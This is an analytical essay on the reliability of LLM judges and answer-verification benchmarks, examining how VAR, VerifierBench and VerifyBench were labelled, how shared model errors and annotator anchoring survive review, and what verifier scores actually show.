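Repeatability is high in the 2026 study, with an average α of 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to 0. Haldar and Hockenmaier let their three judges sample, and α on MT-Bench was only 0.27 to 0.56 over three runs. Qwen3-32B, the most repeatable of these judges, gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61% of the comparisons.

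They conclude that switching off sampling makes judges agree less with people. In their data on summaries, however, it lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation between runs. Taking the majority of three sampled runs had a larger effect, raising balanced accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points.

High repeatability shows only that a judge's output is stable. A judge that always picks the first answer has perfect repeatability, but its choice changes on every pair when the answers are swapped. Qwen 3 8B comes closest to this in the 2026 study. On MT-Bench it has both the highest repeatability, 0.992, and the highest flip rate, and its κ on JudgeBench is the third lowest. Gemini 2.5 Flash shows a milder form of the same pattern. Tev1, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, is an even clearer case. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues,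 it repeated every verdict when given the same prompt again, but swapping the answers changed 24 of 100 verdicts.

Statistics borrowed from educational testing can also miss a judge's errors. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check science answers against lists of ten claims, for which the correct labels were known by construction. The Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers, was 0.522 for the judge's labels and 0.523 for the error-free ones. In simulations with the judge's error rate held fixed, changing the spread of quality among the answers moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68. Comparing the judge's labels with the correct ones showed that it accepted 10.4% of the claims that were missing from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Repeating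 the same prompt would not have revealed this leniency, because the judge would have been lenient each time.

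## The VAR dataset: two rounds of GPT-4o labels followed by human review

Chen and colleagues built the VAR (Verify Answer for Reasoning) dataset in 2025 to train and test their xVerify models. GPT-4o labelled every answer twice, under different prompts, and people then reviewed part of the training data and all of the test data. Most of the training labels therefore depend only on GPT-4o's two verdicts, and asking the same model twice is a weak way to find its mistakes.

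Outside the harder mathematics, people review only the training items on which GPT-4o's two labels disagree. This saves a lot of work, but people never see the items that GPT-4o mislabelled both times. How much this matters depends on how many errors the two passes share, which Chen and colleagues do not report.

### From 191,600 answers to three sets

The questions come from 24 benchmarks, mostly in English or Chinese, and are of four types: multiple choice, mathematics, short answer and classification. Chen and colleagues ran 19 models on them, including several reasoning models whose responses can exceed 6,000 characters. They used eight versions of the prompt, which differed in whether they included five worked examples, an instruction to reason step by step, and a fixed form for the final answer. This produced 191,600 answers, of which they kept about a quarter.

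| | Training set | Test set | Generalization set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 36,941 | 5,194 | 5,366 |
| Items after augmentation | 43,204 | 6,122 | 6,468 |
| Benchmarks | 17 | the same 17 | 7 others |
| Models that wrote the answers | 15 | the same 15 | all 19 |
| GPT-4o passes | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Items that people labelled | harder mathematics and disagreements | all | all |

Chen and colleagues augmented the dataset, making new items by rewriting existing ones. They renumbered the options of multiple-choice questions, added or removed wrong options, and reworded the sentence that states the final answer. For mathematics, GPT-4o wrote equivalent expressions, such as 2.7 × 10⁴ for 27000. The paper describes augmentation after labelling. If the new items kept the original labels, any wrong label was repeated in every item made from it, and any expression that was not equivalent added a new error.

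In both labelling passes, GPT-4o saw the question, the reference answer and the response, and reasoned step by step before giving its verdict. The passes differed only in their instructions. One prompt had rules for special cases, such as judging the final answer when a response gives several and accepting equivalent mathematical expressions. The other had no such rules and included an instruction to compare the response with the key points of the reference. GPT-4o was also one of the 19 models that wrote the answers, so it labelled some of its own work, including about 5% of the generalization set.

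### What the annotators did

Eight people worked on the labels for 15 working days. Six of them, with bachelor's degrees, did the bulk of the labelling. The other two, with master's degrees, reviewed complex cases and settled disagreements between annotators. The guidelines asked for a label of "correct" or "incorrect" depending on whether the response matched the reference, and they covered several awkward cases:

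| Case | Rule |
|---|---|
| The option letter and the option's content conflict | The content decides |
| The response gives one answer, then calculates another | The later answer counts |
| A long response never settles on an answer | Incorrect |
| The response breaks off during a final check | A clear earlier answer counts; without one, incorrect |
| An irrelevant response happens to contain the right answer | Incorrect |
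| The annotator lacks the knowledge to decide | Skip it and leave it to a more qualified annotator |

GPT-4o's prompts differed somewhat from the guidelines. Under the first prompt, a response was correct if it clearly gave either the correct option's letter or its content, so a response with the right letter but the wrong content would tend to be labelled correct. Under the guidelines, that response is incorrect. The guidelines also require exact string matches for names, places and dates, whereas the first prompt required only the same content and meaning. Neither prompt covered responses that break off or that contain the right answer by accident.

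As a result, the training labels mix two standards. A response with the right letter but the wrong content is labelled "correct" in the training set if GPT-4o accepted it in both passes, though people would have labelled it "incorrect" in the test set. Such cases may be rare, but repeating the question does not remove them, because the instructions cause the error.

The description of the annotation does not report agreement between people. It mentions disagreements among "multiple annotators", so at least some items had more than one label, but it does not report how many items did. The workload suggests that labelling every item twice would have been difficult. The test and generalization sets contain 10,560 items before augmentation. To label each item once, the six main annotators would each have to label 117 items per day. To label each item twice, they would each have to label 235 per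 day, or about one every two minutes, before any work on the training set. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, by contrast, two people independently labelled every example in the validation sample, and the paper reports their agreement with GPT-4o (κ = 0.93).

Chen and colleagues also don't say whether the annotators saw GPT-4o's labels. They list four fields for each item in the labelling tool: the question, the response, the correct answer and the range of possible answers. GPT-4o's label is not among them, which suggests that the annotators didn't see it. This matters most for the test set, where GPT-4o's measured accuracy would be too high if the annotators saw its labels and tended to accept them.

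### How many errors survive two passes

If each pass mislabels 4% of the 36,941 training items (about 1,478) and the errors are independent, both passes are wrong on 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the items, or about 59. Because there are only two possible labels, two wrong labels for the same item always match, so these 59 items show no disagreement and keep their wrong labels.

Errors by the same model are unlikely to be independent. If GPT-4o misreads a notation or accepts a certain kind of incomplete answer under one prompt, it will often do the same under another. If half of each pass's errors recurred in the other pass, both would be wrong on 2% of the items, and about 740 wrong labels would remain, over twelve times as many as if the errors were independent.

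| Share of each pass's errors that the other repeats | Wrong labels on which both agree | Disagreements sent to people |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 59 | 2,837 |
| 25% | 369 | 2,216 |
| 50% | 739 | 1,478 |
| 75% | 1,108 | 739 |
| 100% | 1,478 | 0 |

The passes agree more often as more errors survive. They agree on 92.3% of the items if their errors are independent, 96% if they share half their errors, and 100% if they share all of them.

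More generally, if each pass errs on a share e of the items and both err on a share b, they disagree on

d = 2(e − b)

The disagreement rate d is known once both passes finish, but it does not determine e or b. For example, d would be 4% if each pass erred independently on about 2% of the items, which would leave about 15 wrong labels. It would also be 4% if each pass erred on 10% of the items and the two shared four fifths of those errors, which would leave nearly 3,000.

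These figures don't account for the human review of harder mathematics, which must have removed some of the shared errors. But the assumed error rate of 4% is realistic. Chen and colleagues later tested GPT-4o as a grader with a prompt almost identical to the first labelling prompt. Its verdicts differed from the human-reviewed labels on 3.1% of the test set and 4.1% of the generalization set.

Shared errors also harm a model trained on the labels more than the same number of scattered errors, which have no pattern to learn and tend to cancel out over a large training set. An error that GPT-4o makes under two different prompts is more likely to follow a pattern that a verifier can learn.

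A small extra check would have measured how often the two passes share errors. In 500 randomly chosen items on which the passes agree, people should find about one error if errors are independent and about ten if half are shared. Chen and colleagues already had better data, because every item in the test and generalization sets has two GPT-4o labels and at least one human label. They could count how often people overruled two passes that agreed. That count would give b directly for the test set and a good estimate of it for the training set, which came from the same pool.

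### Checking by the same model or by another

Would a different model have made a better second annotator? The evidence is mixed, partly because studies mean different things by checking.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 open models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, logic and knowledge. The models solved the problems and then judged solutions written by themselves, by other models in their family and by models from other families. To measure how useful a checker is, the study defines verifier gain:

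gain = precision of the checker − accuracy of the solver

Precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If the solver keeps trying until the checker accepts a solution, the system's accuracy approaches this precision. Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time and a checker accepts 90% of correct solutions. If the checker also accepts 60% of wrong solutions, precision is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24) = 69%, a gain of 9 points over the solver alone. If it accepts only 20% of wrong solutions, precision is 87%, a gain of 27 points.

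Gains were smallest when models checked their own solutions and largest when they checked solutions from other model families. Among 21 models with instruction or reasoning training, the better solvers were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Gains also fell as the solver's and checker's answers became more alike. Lu and colleagues suggest that the newest models gain little from checking themselves partly because they already do so while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 models' outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek models', compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

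These checkers had no reference answer, so they had to work out whether a solution was right. GPT-4o had the reference when it labelled VAR and mostly compared two answers, which is easier and makes a shared mistake in reasoning less likely. The study therefore supports using a different model for the second pass, but it does not show how many errors GPT-4o made in both passes.

Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (*AI Annotation Orchestration*, 2026) found the opposite for labels. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Sonnet assign 1,881 utterances by mathematics tutors to one of eleven categories, such as giving a hint or correcting an error. The same model or a different one then checked each label against the category definitions and kept or changed it. Average κ with the reference labels was 0.32 before review, 0.64 after a model reviewed its own labels and 0.44 after a different model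 reviewed them.

The way the reference labels were made weakens this result. One researcher and Gemini 2.5 Flash each labelled all the utterances. Where they differed, on 501 utterances, a second person chose between the two labels without knowing which was which. Nobody reviewed the 73% on which they agreed, and the second person chose Gemini's label for 53% of the rest. Gemini's original labels therefore match about 87.5% of the reference labels. A different model that changes Gemini's labels may move them away from the reference, while Gemini may move other models' labels toward it. This fits the results, in which Gemini often improved Claude's labels and GPT-5 often made Gemini's worse. Ahtisham and colleagues argue against such a bias because Gemini's unreviewed labels were not much better than the other models'. But after reviewing its own labels, Gemini had the highest reported κ,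 0.77.

Some of the averages also conflict. The paper reports 0.77 for Gemini, 0.73 for GPT-5, and above 0.60 for all three models. If those figures refer to self-review, the overall average must be at least 0.70, not 0.64.

Even if self-review improves labels, VAR's second pass may not have worked well. In the tutoring data, the categories overlap and the first labels were poor, so rereading the definitions could correct many careless choices. VAR's second pass only selected items for people to review, so it helped only where its verdict differed from a wrong first verdict. A model from another developer would probably have differed from more of the wrong first verdicts, although different models share errors too.

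### Scores against the human-reviewed labels

Chen and colleagues trained 14 xVerify models from open models of different sizes and families. They compared these models with GPT-4o, other judge models and rule-based graders on the test and generalization sets. The table gives accuracy on all items, then accuracy and F1 on mathematics alone.

| Grader | Test, all | Generalization, all | Test, mathematics (accuracy / F1) | Generalization, mathematics (accuracy / F1) |
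|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-14B-Ia | 97.2% | 96.7% | 96.2% / 95.7% | 95.7% / 90.2% |
| xVerify-7B-I | 97.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% / 95.9% | 94.9% / 87.9% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.9% | 95.5% | 94.6% / 93.7% | 91.9% / 80.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 96.2% | 95.8% / 95.3% | 94.8% / 87.9% |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 97.0% | 95.9% | 95.9% / 95.4% | 94.7% / 88.3% |
| CompassJudger-1-32B | 91.7% | 92.0% | 84.3% / 84.1% | 84.9% / 72.1% |
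| OpenCompass (rules) | 79.6% | 78.2% | 84.7% / 79.3% | 84.4% / 47.2% |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 65.9% | 55.5% | 86.7% / 82.6% | 87.7% / 64.2% |

The rule-based graders do much worse overall, partly because of how they were tested. Math-Verify is a tool for mathematics and is about 87% accurate on math questions, but its overall score is low because Chen and colleagues also ran it on multiple-choice, short-answer and classification questions. Its F1 on the classification items in the test set is 0, which means it did not accept a single correct answer.

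The paper is also inconsistent in how it scores question types that a grader cannot handle. OpenCompass and the DeepSeek-Math grader both handle only multiple choice and mathematics, and they are almost equally accurate on those types in the test set. OpenCompass scores 72.5% on multiple choice and 84.7% on mathematics, and the DeepSeek-Math grader scores 75.2% and 84.3%. But the paper gives OpenCompass an overall accuracy of 79.6% and the DeepSeek-Math grader 52.5%. The published item counts show that the OpenCompass figure leaves out the other question types, while the DeepSeek-Math figure counts all of those items as errors.

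The last column contains another puzzle. GPT-4o's accuracy on mathematics is about 95% on the generalization set, close to its 96% on the test set, but its F1 drops from 95% to 88%. The four counts are not in the paper, but accuracy and F1 together determine the true positives, the true negatives and the total number of errors:

| GPT-4o on mathematics | Test set | Generalization set |
|---|---|---|
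| Items | 2,331 | 1,948 |
| Correct answers accepted (TP) | 986 | 371 |
| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 1,247 | 1,475 |
| Errors (FP + FN) | 98 | 102 |
| Accuracy | 95.8% | 94.8% |
| F1 | 95.3% | 87.9% |

GPT-4o made about the same number of errors on each set, but the mathematics in the generalization set comes from LiveMathBench, a hard benchmark on which only about a fifth of the answers are correct. F1 excludes the 1,475 wrong answers that GPT-4o rejected, so GPT-4o's 102 errors are weighed against only 371 true positives.

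GPT-4o's F1 falls between the two sets mostly because the mix of answers changes. These problems are slightly harder to grade, since its error rate rises from 4.2% to 5.2%, but its F1 would have dropped to about 90% even at the old error rate. The effect of the mix is clearer for Math-Verify, whose accuracy rises by one point while its F1 falls by 18. Chen and colleagues instead take F1 scores below 90% as a sign that the problems are hard to grade.

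### What a lead of half a point means

The best xVerify model on the test set, xVerify-7B-I, beats the better GPT-4o setup there by 0.55 points. It makes 153 errors on 6,122 items, 34 fewer than GPT-4o's 187. On the generalization set, it leads the better GPT-4o setup by about 12 items out of 6,468, which could easily be chance. A different xVerify model does best there, with a lead of about 30 items. Choosing the best of 14 models on the same data used to score it also makes its lead look a little larger than it is.

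Errors in VAR's human labels could be as large as xVerify's lead on the test set, which is 34 items. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, that is 61 items, enough to produce or hide the lead. In the trivia study by Thakur and colleagues, individual annotators disagreed with the majority on 1.5% of answers, nearly three times xVerify's lead in percentage terms. VAR's labels may be better or worse than that, but nobody can tell without a figure for agreement between its annotators.

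Still, a verifier trained largely on GPT-4o's labels can be better than GPT-4o. People corrected the training items on which the two passes disagreed, along with the harder mathematics, so the training set is more accurate than either pass alone. Training can also average out random errors in the labels. Finally, xVerify was trained on VAR's question formats and artificial rewordings, which also appear in the test set. This helps on VAR but may not help on other data, so the test sets built by other groups, described in the next section, are a better guide.

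None of this removes the errors that both GPT-4o passes shared. If a verifier learned one of these errors, it and GPT-4o would both be marked wrong against the human-reviewed test labels, and the gap between their scores would not change. xVerify could therefore score higher than GPT-4o while repeating many of its mistakes. Comparing the 153 test items that xVerify-7B-I got wrong with the 187 that GPT-4o got wrong would show how often this happened. If most of the 153 are also among the 187, xVerify probably inherited those errors or the human labels are wrong, and rechecking the items could show which.

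There is firmer evidence that a very small model can grade answers about as well as GPT-4o. xVerify-0.5B-I, the smallest of the 14, comes within 0.1 points of the better GPT-4o setup on the test set. Before training on VAR, its base model reached only 66.7%. Grading 800 items with GPT-4o cost $1.48 to $2.45, which adds up quickly when developers grade thousands of answers from every new model.

Chen and colleagues also removed the question from the prompt, leaving only the response and the reference. Accuracy fell by 0.1 to 0.8 points for the two models they tested. xVerify therefore mostly compares answers and hardly uses the question. This suits its task, but it also makes xVerify unlikely to catch an irrelevant response that happens to contain the right answer.

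OpenDataArena, which compares training datasets by testing the models trained on them, already relies on xVerify-9B-C to grade four reasoning benchmarks: ARC-C, BBH, KOR-Bench and GPQA. VAR includes questions from GPQA but not from BBH or KOR-Bench, so test scores on VAR are weaker evidence of how accurate the verdicts are on those two benchmarks. If GPT-4o's labels trained xVerify to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, OpenDataArena would overrate a dataset that teaches models to give such answers.

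## VerifierBench and VerifyBench: sending people the answers that models dispute

Test sets from two other groups allow a better comparison of xVerify and GPT-4o. *CompassVerifier* (2025) introduced VerifierBench along with a family of trained verifiers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test set of the same name and a harder companion, VerifyBench-Hard. Both groups had far more model answers than people could label, so for VerifierBench and VerifyBench-Hard they had several models judge the answers and sent people only those on which the models disagreed.

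Sending people the answers that models dispute focuses their time where automated graders make mistakes. However, scores on such a set don't measure how often a grader errs on ordinary answers, and people never see the answers that all the models misjudge in the same way.

### From 1.3 million answers to 2,817

VerifierBench began with 1,325,293 answers by 53 models to questions in mathematics, science, knowledge and general reasoning. Its developers narrowed them down in three stages:

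| Stage | Who judges | Where the answers go |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, plus Math-Verify on three mathematics datasets | Unanimous answers leave the dataset as too easy; the rest go to stage 2 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V3, under several prompts | Answers with consistent verdicts become training data (54,420 answers); the rest go to stage 3 |
| 3 | People, who label about 5,000 answers | 2,817 answers form the test set |

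The Qwen models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, while DeepSeek-V3 reasoned step by step. Some datasets needed an extra round with tailored prompts, such as Chinese prompts for a set of Chinese questions. Before stage 3, a script removed duplicate responses, and DeepSeek-V3 identified proofs, open-ended questions and incomplete reference answers. After labelling, the developers removed some similar incorrect answers to balance the set. The set now has 1,092 correct, 1,526 incorrect and 199 invalid answers, about one in 470 of the original pool. Of these, 355 come from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark with some wrong reference answers.

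Stage 1 normally removes answers that all three Qwen models misjudge in the same way, so these shared errors don't harm the training data, unlike those in VAR. But they can't be detected using the test set, and they may be common because the three judges belong to one model family. Stage 2 has the same weakness as VAR, though with a different model, because the training labels depend on DeepSeek-V3 agreeing with itself.

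Most of the disputed answers turned out to be incorrect. *CompassVerifier* suggests this may mean that model graders tend to accept wrong answers, but it could also reflect the pool of answers, which includes hard benchmarks on which models usually fail. If most answers in the pool are wrong, most disputes will concern wrong answers even when graders are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers.

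The paper's own results suggest the opposite for GPT-4o. Its accuracy and F1 on the 900 mathematics items imply that it accepted about 87 correct answers. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 300 correct answers, so the set must contain at least that many. GPT-4o therefore rejected more than 200 correct answers, which make up at least about two thirds of its 325 errors. Among answers that are formulas, it accepted about 7 of at least 86 correct ones. In this test it had to give a verdict without reasoning, which is a poor way to check whether two long formulas are equivalent.

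### The "invalid" label and the catalogue of error patterns

The label "invalid" covers both failures of the model under test and failures of the benchmark. The response may break off, repeat itself endlessly or refuse to answer, or the question or reference answer may have a serious fault, such as missing text.

The grading prompt allows for broken responses, but it tells the grader to treat the reference as always correct and the question as always valid. A grader that follows the prompt will get an item wrong if people marked it invalid because of its reference. There may be few such items, since the developers tried to remove items with incomplete references before people labelled the rest.

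General models also fail to flag many broken responses. GPT-4o's accuracy falls from 76.4% to 67.7% when it has to tell "invalid" from "incorrect", while CompassVerifier-32B's falls only from 90.8% to 89.4%. The distinction matters most when a grader's verdicts serve as the reward in training, because a model might learn to produce garbled responses that the grader accepts.

VerifierBench's annotators had to write down a reason for every label. The developers sorted these reasons into more than 30 patterns, each with a ruling. Some examples:

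| Response | Ruling |
|---|---|
| An equivalent formula in a different form | Correct |
| An equivalent formula, not fully simplified, when the question asks for simplification | Incorrect |
| One of several listed answers, when the question doesn't ask for all of them | Correct |
| One of several listed answers, when the question asks for all of them | Incorrect |
| A different unit, but the same quantity after conversion | Correct |
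| The right option letter followed by unrelated content | Incorrect |
| A numerical interval that wrongly includes or excludes an endpoint | Incorrect |
| A clearly truncated response | Invalid |

Several of these rulings depend on what the question asks for. A grader that only compares the response with the reference can't tell whether the question requires a simplified formula. xVerify is close to such a grader, since removing the question barely changed its accuracy on VAR. This may be one reason it does poorly on formulas in VerifierBench, where the three xVerify models have F1 scores between 22% and 30%.

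VerifierBench's rulings also differ from VAR's in places. If a response states a clear answer and then breaks off while double-checking it, VAR's guidelines count the answer, but VerifierBench would probably label the response invalid. A verifier trained on VAR would then get the item wrong because it learned a different rule.

CompassVerifier, by contrast, had the advantage of being trained on the same conventions that the test set's annotators followed. Its developers turned the patterns into templates, from which DeepSeek-V3 generated 24,294 training examples. These had a modest effect on the score. CompassVerifier-7B reached 84.0% on VerifierBench without any added data and 86.4% with the pattern examples alone. Adding 18,118 examples of equivalent formulas brought it to 87.5%.

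### Scores on VerifierBench

The table gives each grader's average over the four subject areas. Accuracy and F1 count "invalid" as "incorrect".

| Grader | Accuracy | F1 | Accuracy, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| CompassVerifier-32B | 90.8% | 87.7% | 84.1% |
| CompassVerifier-7B | 87.5% | 83.4% | 79.4% |
| CompassVerifier-3B | 85.0% | 80.4% | 76.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.1% | 69.8% | 66.6% |
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 79.8% | 70.0% | 61.7% |
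| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.1% | 70.3% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.4% | 59.1% | 63.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 63.8% | 42.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.9% | 42.1% | 53.0% |

Qwen2.5-7B does worse than a grader that rejected every answer, which would be right on 61% of the items. This is largely because of how the developers chose the items. When three graders disagree about an answer, at most two of them can be right, which caps their average accuracy at 67%. The cap isn't strict here, because Math-Verify also voted on some items and the scores merge two of the three labels, but the three Qwen2.5 models that voted still average only 59.7%. DeepSeek-V3 has a similar handicap, since the test set consists of answers on which its own verdicts conflicted. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 took no part in the selection.

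A training experiment in the same paper shows that graders can compare differently on ordinary answers than on VerifierBench. The developers trained a small model on mathematics problems, using different graders to reward correct answers. The model's score on MATH500, a standard set of mathematics problems, rose from 34.1% to 63.1% with Math-Verify as the grader, to 81.6% with Qwen2.5-32B, and to 83.3% with CompassVerifier-32B. Qwen2.5-32B scores 27 points below CompassVerifier-32B on VerifierBench, but the models trained with them differed by less than 2 points on each of three mathematics tests.

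### How people labelled VerifyBench

For the main VerifyBench set, people checked the sampled answers whether or not models disputed them. Yan and colleagues took 8,000 questions from 41 sources, split equally among four answer types: numbers, expressions, multiple-choice options and text. They had 22 models answer each question. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, then labelled all 176,000 answers as correct or incorrect. For each question, the researchers kept two answers that Llama had labelled correct and two that it had labelled incorrect.

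At least two people checked each of these labels. The four annotators were students or recent graduates working on language models, and two more senior annotators, both doctoral students, settled any disagreements. If two people checked each of the 32,000 answers, each of the four annotators gave about 16,000 verdicts. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. Because the labels are balanced, a grader that accepts or rejects every answer scores 50%, and accuracy equals balanced accuracy.

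The annotators saw Llama's labels already filled in on the page and had instructions to correct whatever was wrong. People who check labels this way may accept them too readily, a tendency known as anchoring.

The scores suggest that this did limited damage. Llama-3.3-70B agrees with the final labels on only 83% of the items, compared with 96% for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI that played no part in the labelling. If the annotators had accepted what they saw, Llama would have had the highest score. If Llama gave much the same verdicts in the test as in the labelling, people corrected about 335 of its labels in the final set. gpt-oss-120b differs from the final labels on 83 items, and some of those are its own mistakes. So people probably caught at least 80% of Llama's errors, not counting any that gpt-oss-120b shares.

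### Why a three-to-two split limits the scores

VerifyBench-Hard selects answers on which models disagree. Eighteen open models wrote about 1.45 million answers, and five models judged them: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-4-Scout, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3-32B. At least one of the five, Qwen2.5-72B, had also written some of the answers. Yan and colleagues kept the answers on which the judges split three to two, sampled 2,000 of them and had people label these by the same procedure, this time without showing a model's label. Removing unsuitable items left 1,000 answers, of which 291 are correct and 709 wrong.

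On every one of these items, either three of the five models were right or only two were. Their average accuracy must therefore lie between 40% and 60%, however good the models are and however easy the items. If m is the share of items on which the majority was right, the average is

0.4 + 0.2 · m

A panel of five excellent graders would score no higher than a panel of five poor ones, but it would have to grade far more answers to find 1,000 such splits.

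In the published table, the five models score 54.7%, 48.5%, 62.4%, 65.4% and 71.8%, an average of 60.6%. That is slightly more than the maximum, so some of their verdicts must have changed between the selection and the test. We would expect this if verdicts are partly random, because the selection picks out mistakes that models made by chance, and they don't repeat all of them in a second run.

The choice of prompt has a similar effect. In *CompassVerifier*, Qwen2.5-72B scored about 63% on the same set with the prompt from VerifyBench, close to the figure in the published table, and 78.5% with CompassVerifier's own prompt. The F1 scores show that the model accepted about 180 correct answers under both prompts, but the number of wrong answers it rejected rose from about 455 to 612. An item that is hard for a model under one prompt may therefore be much easier under another.

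To get from a score on disputed answers to an error rate in ordinary use, one also needs to know how common such disputes are. Suppose 5% of ordinary answers produce a three-to-two split, and a grader is right on 70% of these and 99% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 99% = 97.6%

If 5% of answers are disputed, and two graders score 88% and 72% on those and equally well on the rest, their overall accuracy differs by 0.8 points. Yan and colleagues don't report what share of the 1.45 million answers the five models disagreed on, so readers can't do this calculation with real figures.

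VerifyBench-Hard contains none of the errors that all five models share. In the main set, all five can be wrong together on at most 4.2% of items, because that is how often Qwen3-32B, the best of the five, disagrees with the human labels.

### The same graders on four test sets

| Grader | VAR test set | VerifierBench | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-0.5B-I | 96.9% | 79.8% | 82.5% | 78.1% |
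| GPT-4o | 96.4% | 76.4% | 93.2% | 72.6% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | – | 90.8% | 92.6% | 87.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | – | – | 95.9% | 87.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 70.7% | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| Math-Verify | 65.9% | – | 67.0% | 76.0% |
| Rejecting every answer | – | 61.2% | 50.0% | 70.9% |

The text of the VerifyBench paper still gives 72.4% as the best result on the hard set, but its table includes newer graders that reach 87.9%.

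xVerify-0.5B-I is level with GPT-4o on VAR, almost 11 points behind on VerifyBench and more than 5 points ahead on VerifyBench-Hard. The result on the main VerifyBench set is the best guide to ordinary use, since that set is balanced and doesn't depend on disputes between models. It shows that the smallest xVerify model was as good as GPT-4o only on the kind of data that it was trained on. A larger one, xVerify-8B-I, reaches 92.0% on VerifyBench and comes close to GPT-4o.

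The small model's lead over GPT-4o on the hard set comes from multiple-choice questions, which make up 43% of the set. It scores 91.9% on them, compared with GPT-4o's 75.3%. The small model trails by 11 points on numbers and 3 points on expressions. If all four answer types had equal weight, as they do in the main set, its lead would shrink to about 2 points.

The hard set also favours strict graders, because 71% of its answers are wrong. Math-Verify is 26 points behind GPT-4o on VerifyBench but 3 points ahead on VerifyBench-Hard. It accepts few of the correct multiple-choice and text answers, but it also rejects answers it can't parse, which is usually right on the hard set. GPT-4o scores less than 2 points higher on the hard set than a grader that rejects every answer.

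CompassVerifier-32B leads GPT-4o by 14 points on VerifierBench and by 15 on VerifyBench-Hard, whose labelling rules its developers did not set. So its lead on disputed answers isn't just due to having learned its own annotators' conventions. On the main VerifyBench set, however, it gets 12 fewer of the 2,000 items right than GPT-4o, a difference well within chance. The prompts also differed. GPT-4o had to give an immediate verdict on VerifierBench, while general models were prompted to analyze the answer first on VerifyBench.

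Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-120b are practically tied on VerifyBench but 16 points apart on the hard set. Qwen3-32B, unlike gpt-oss-120b, helped select the hard set, which must account for some of the gap. But selection can't account for all the low scores, because GPT-4o didn't help select the set either and does about as badly as Qwen3-32B.

Yan and colleagues also looked at which types of answer in the main set are hardest to grade. GPT-4o correctly grades 98% of answers that are sets, 87% of answers that list several numbers and 78% of equations. Graders often reject a correct list because its numbers are in a different order from the reference, or a correct equation because it is written in a different form.

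### What happens without the reference answer

Yan and colleagues also had 12 models grade VerifyBench without the reference answers. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, so it made five times as many errors. Qwen3-8B lost 18 points and Qwen3-1.7B lost 19. Llama-3.3-70B lost only 8, mainly because it did worse with the reference answers. Only Llama-3.2-1B didn't get worse, and it scored below 50% either way.

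Without the reference, a grader usually has to solve the problem itself, and this changes which models do best. Qwen3-235B scores lower than the much smaller Qwen3-32B with references, but has the highest score, 80.2%, without them. Removing the reference should also reduce scores less for newer models that can solve more of these problems. A grader that could solve every problem would lose nothing, except where the reference is wrong.

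Reference answers also make graders agree more with each other. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had inexpensive models from two families grade answers to 24 open-ended exam questions. The graders normally received an official answer plus a list of criteria and score levels. Removing only the criteria and levels made no measurable difference. When Lin removed the official answer as well, the intraclass correlation, which measures how consistently graders score the same answers, fell from 0.888 to 0.628. Scores also rose, and the amount of reasoning the grader did began to matter.

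Although consistency is not the same as accuracy, the two studies' findings are compatible. A reference answer gives a cheap grader knowledge it lacks. Without one, the quality of the grader's verdict depends on how well it can solve the question itself.

### Blind labelling compared with checking a model's label

Experiments from 2025 give mixed evidence on whether showing annotators a model's label saves time, which would matter to a team with as many answers to label as VerifyBench's. The evidence on how it affects the annotators' labels is clearer. None of these experiments had annotators label whether answers were correct.

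In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the largest comparison, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 people to label themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. Some participants saw no suggested labels, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as text or as highlighted options in the form.

The suggestions had a strong effect on which labels people chose. A majority of the five people chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. All five people chose the same suggested label in 8% of cases without suggestions and in 38% when GPT-4's choices were highlighted. The majority working without suggestions applied one theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, to 4 excerpts, while people who saw suggestions applied it to 19.

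Anchoring also inflated the models' scores. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against the blind labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. For Llama 3.1, the two scores were 0.44 and 0.79.

The suggestions saved no time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt when they worked blind, 66 with highlighted labels and 78 with text suggestions, although those with suggestions also answered an extra question about how helpful they were. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025) did find a time saving in a much smaller test. Two annotators judged which emotions 40 short Polish texts might evoke, first by correcting a model's labels and later without seeing any. Working blind took them about 50% longer, and their agreement was slightly lower. This is weak evidence on both points, because the test had only two annotators and the correction task always came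 first.

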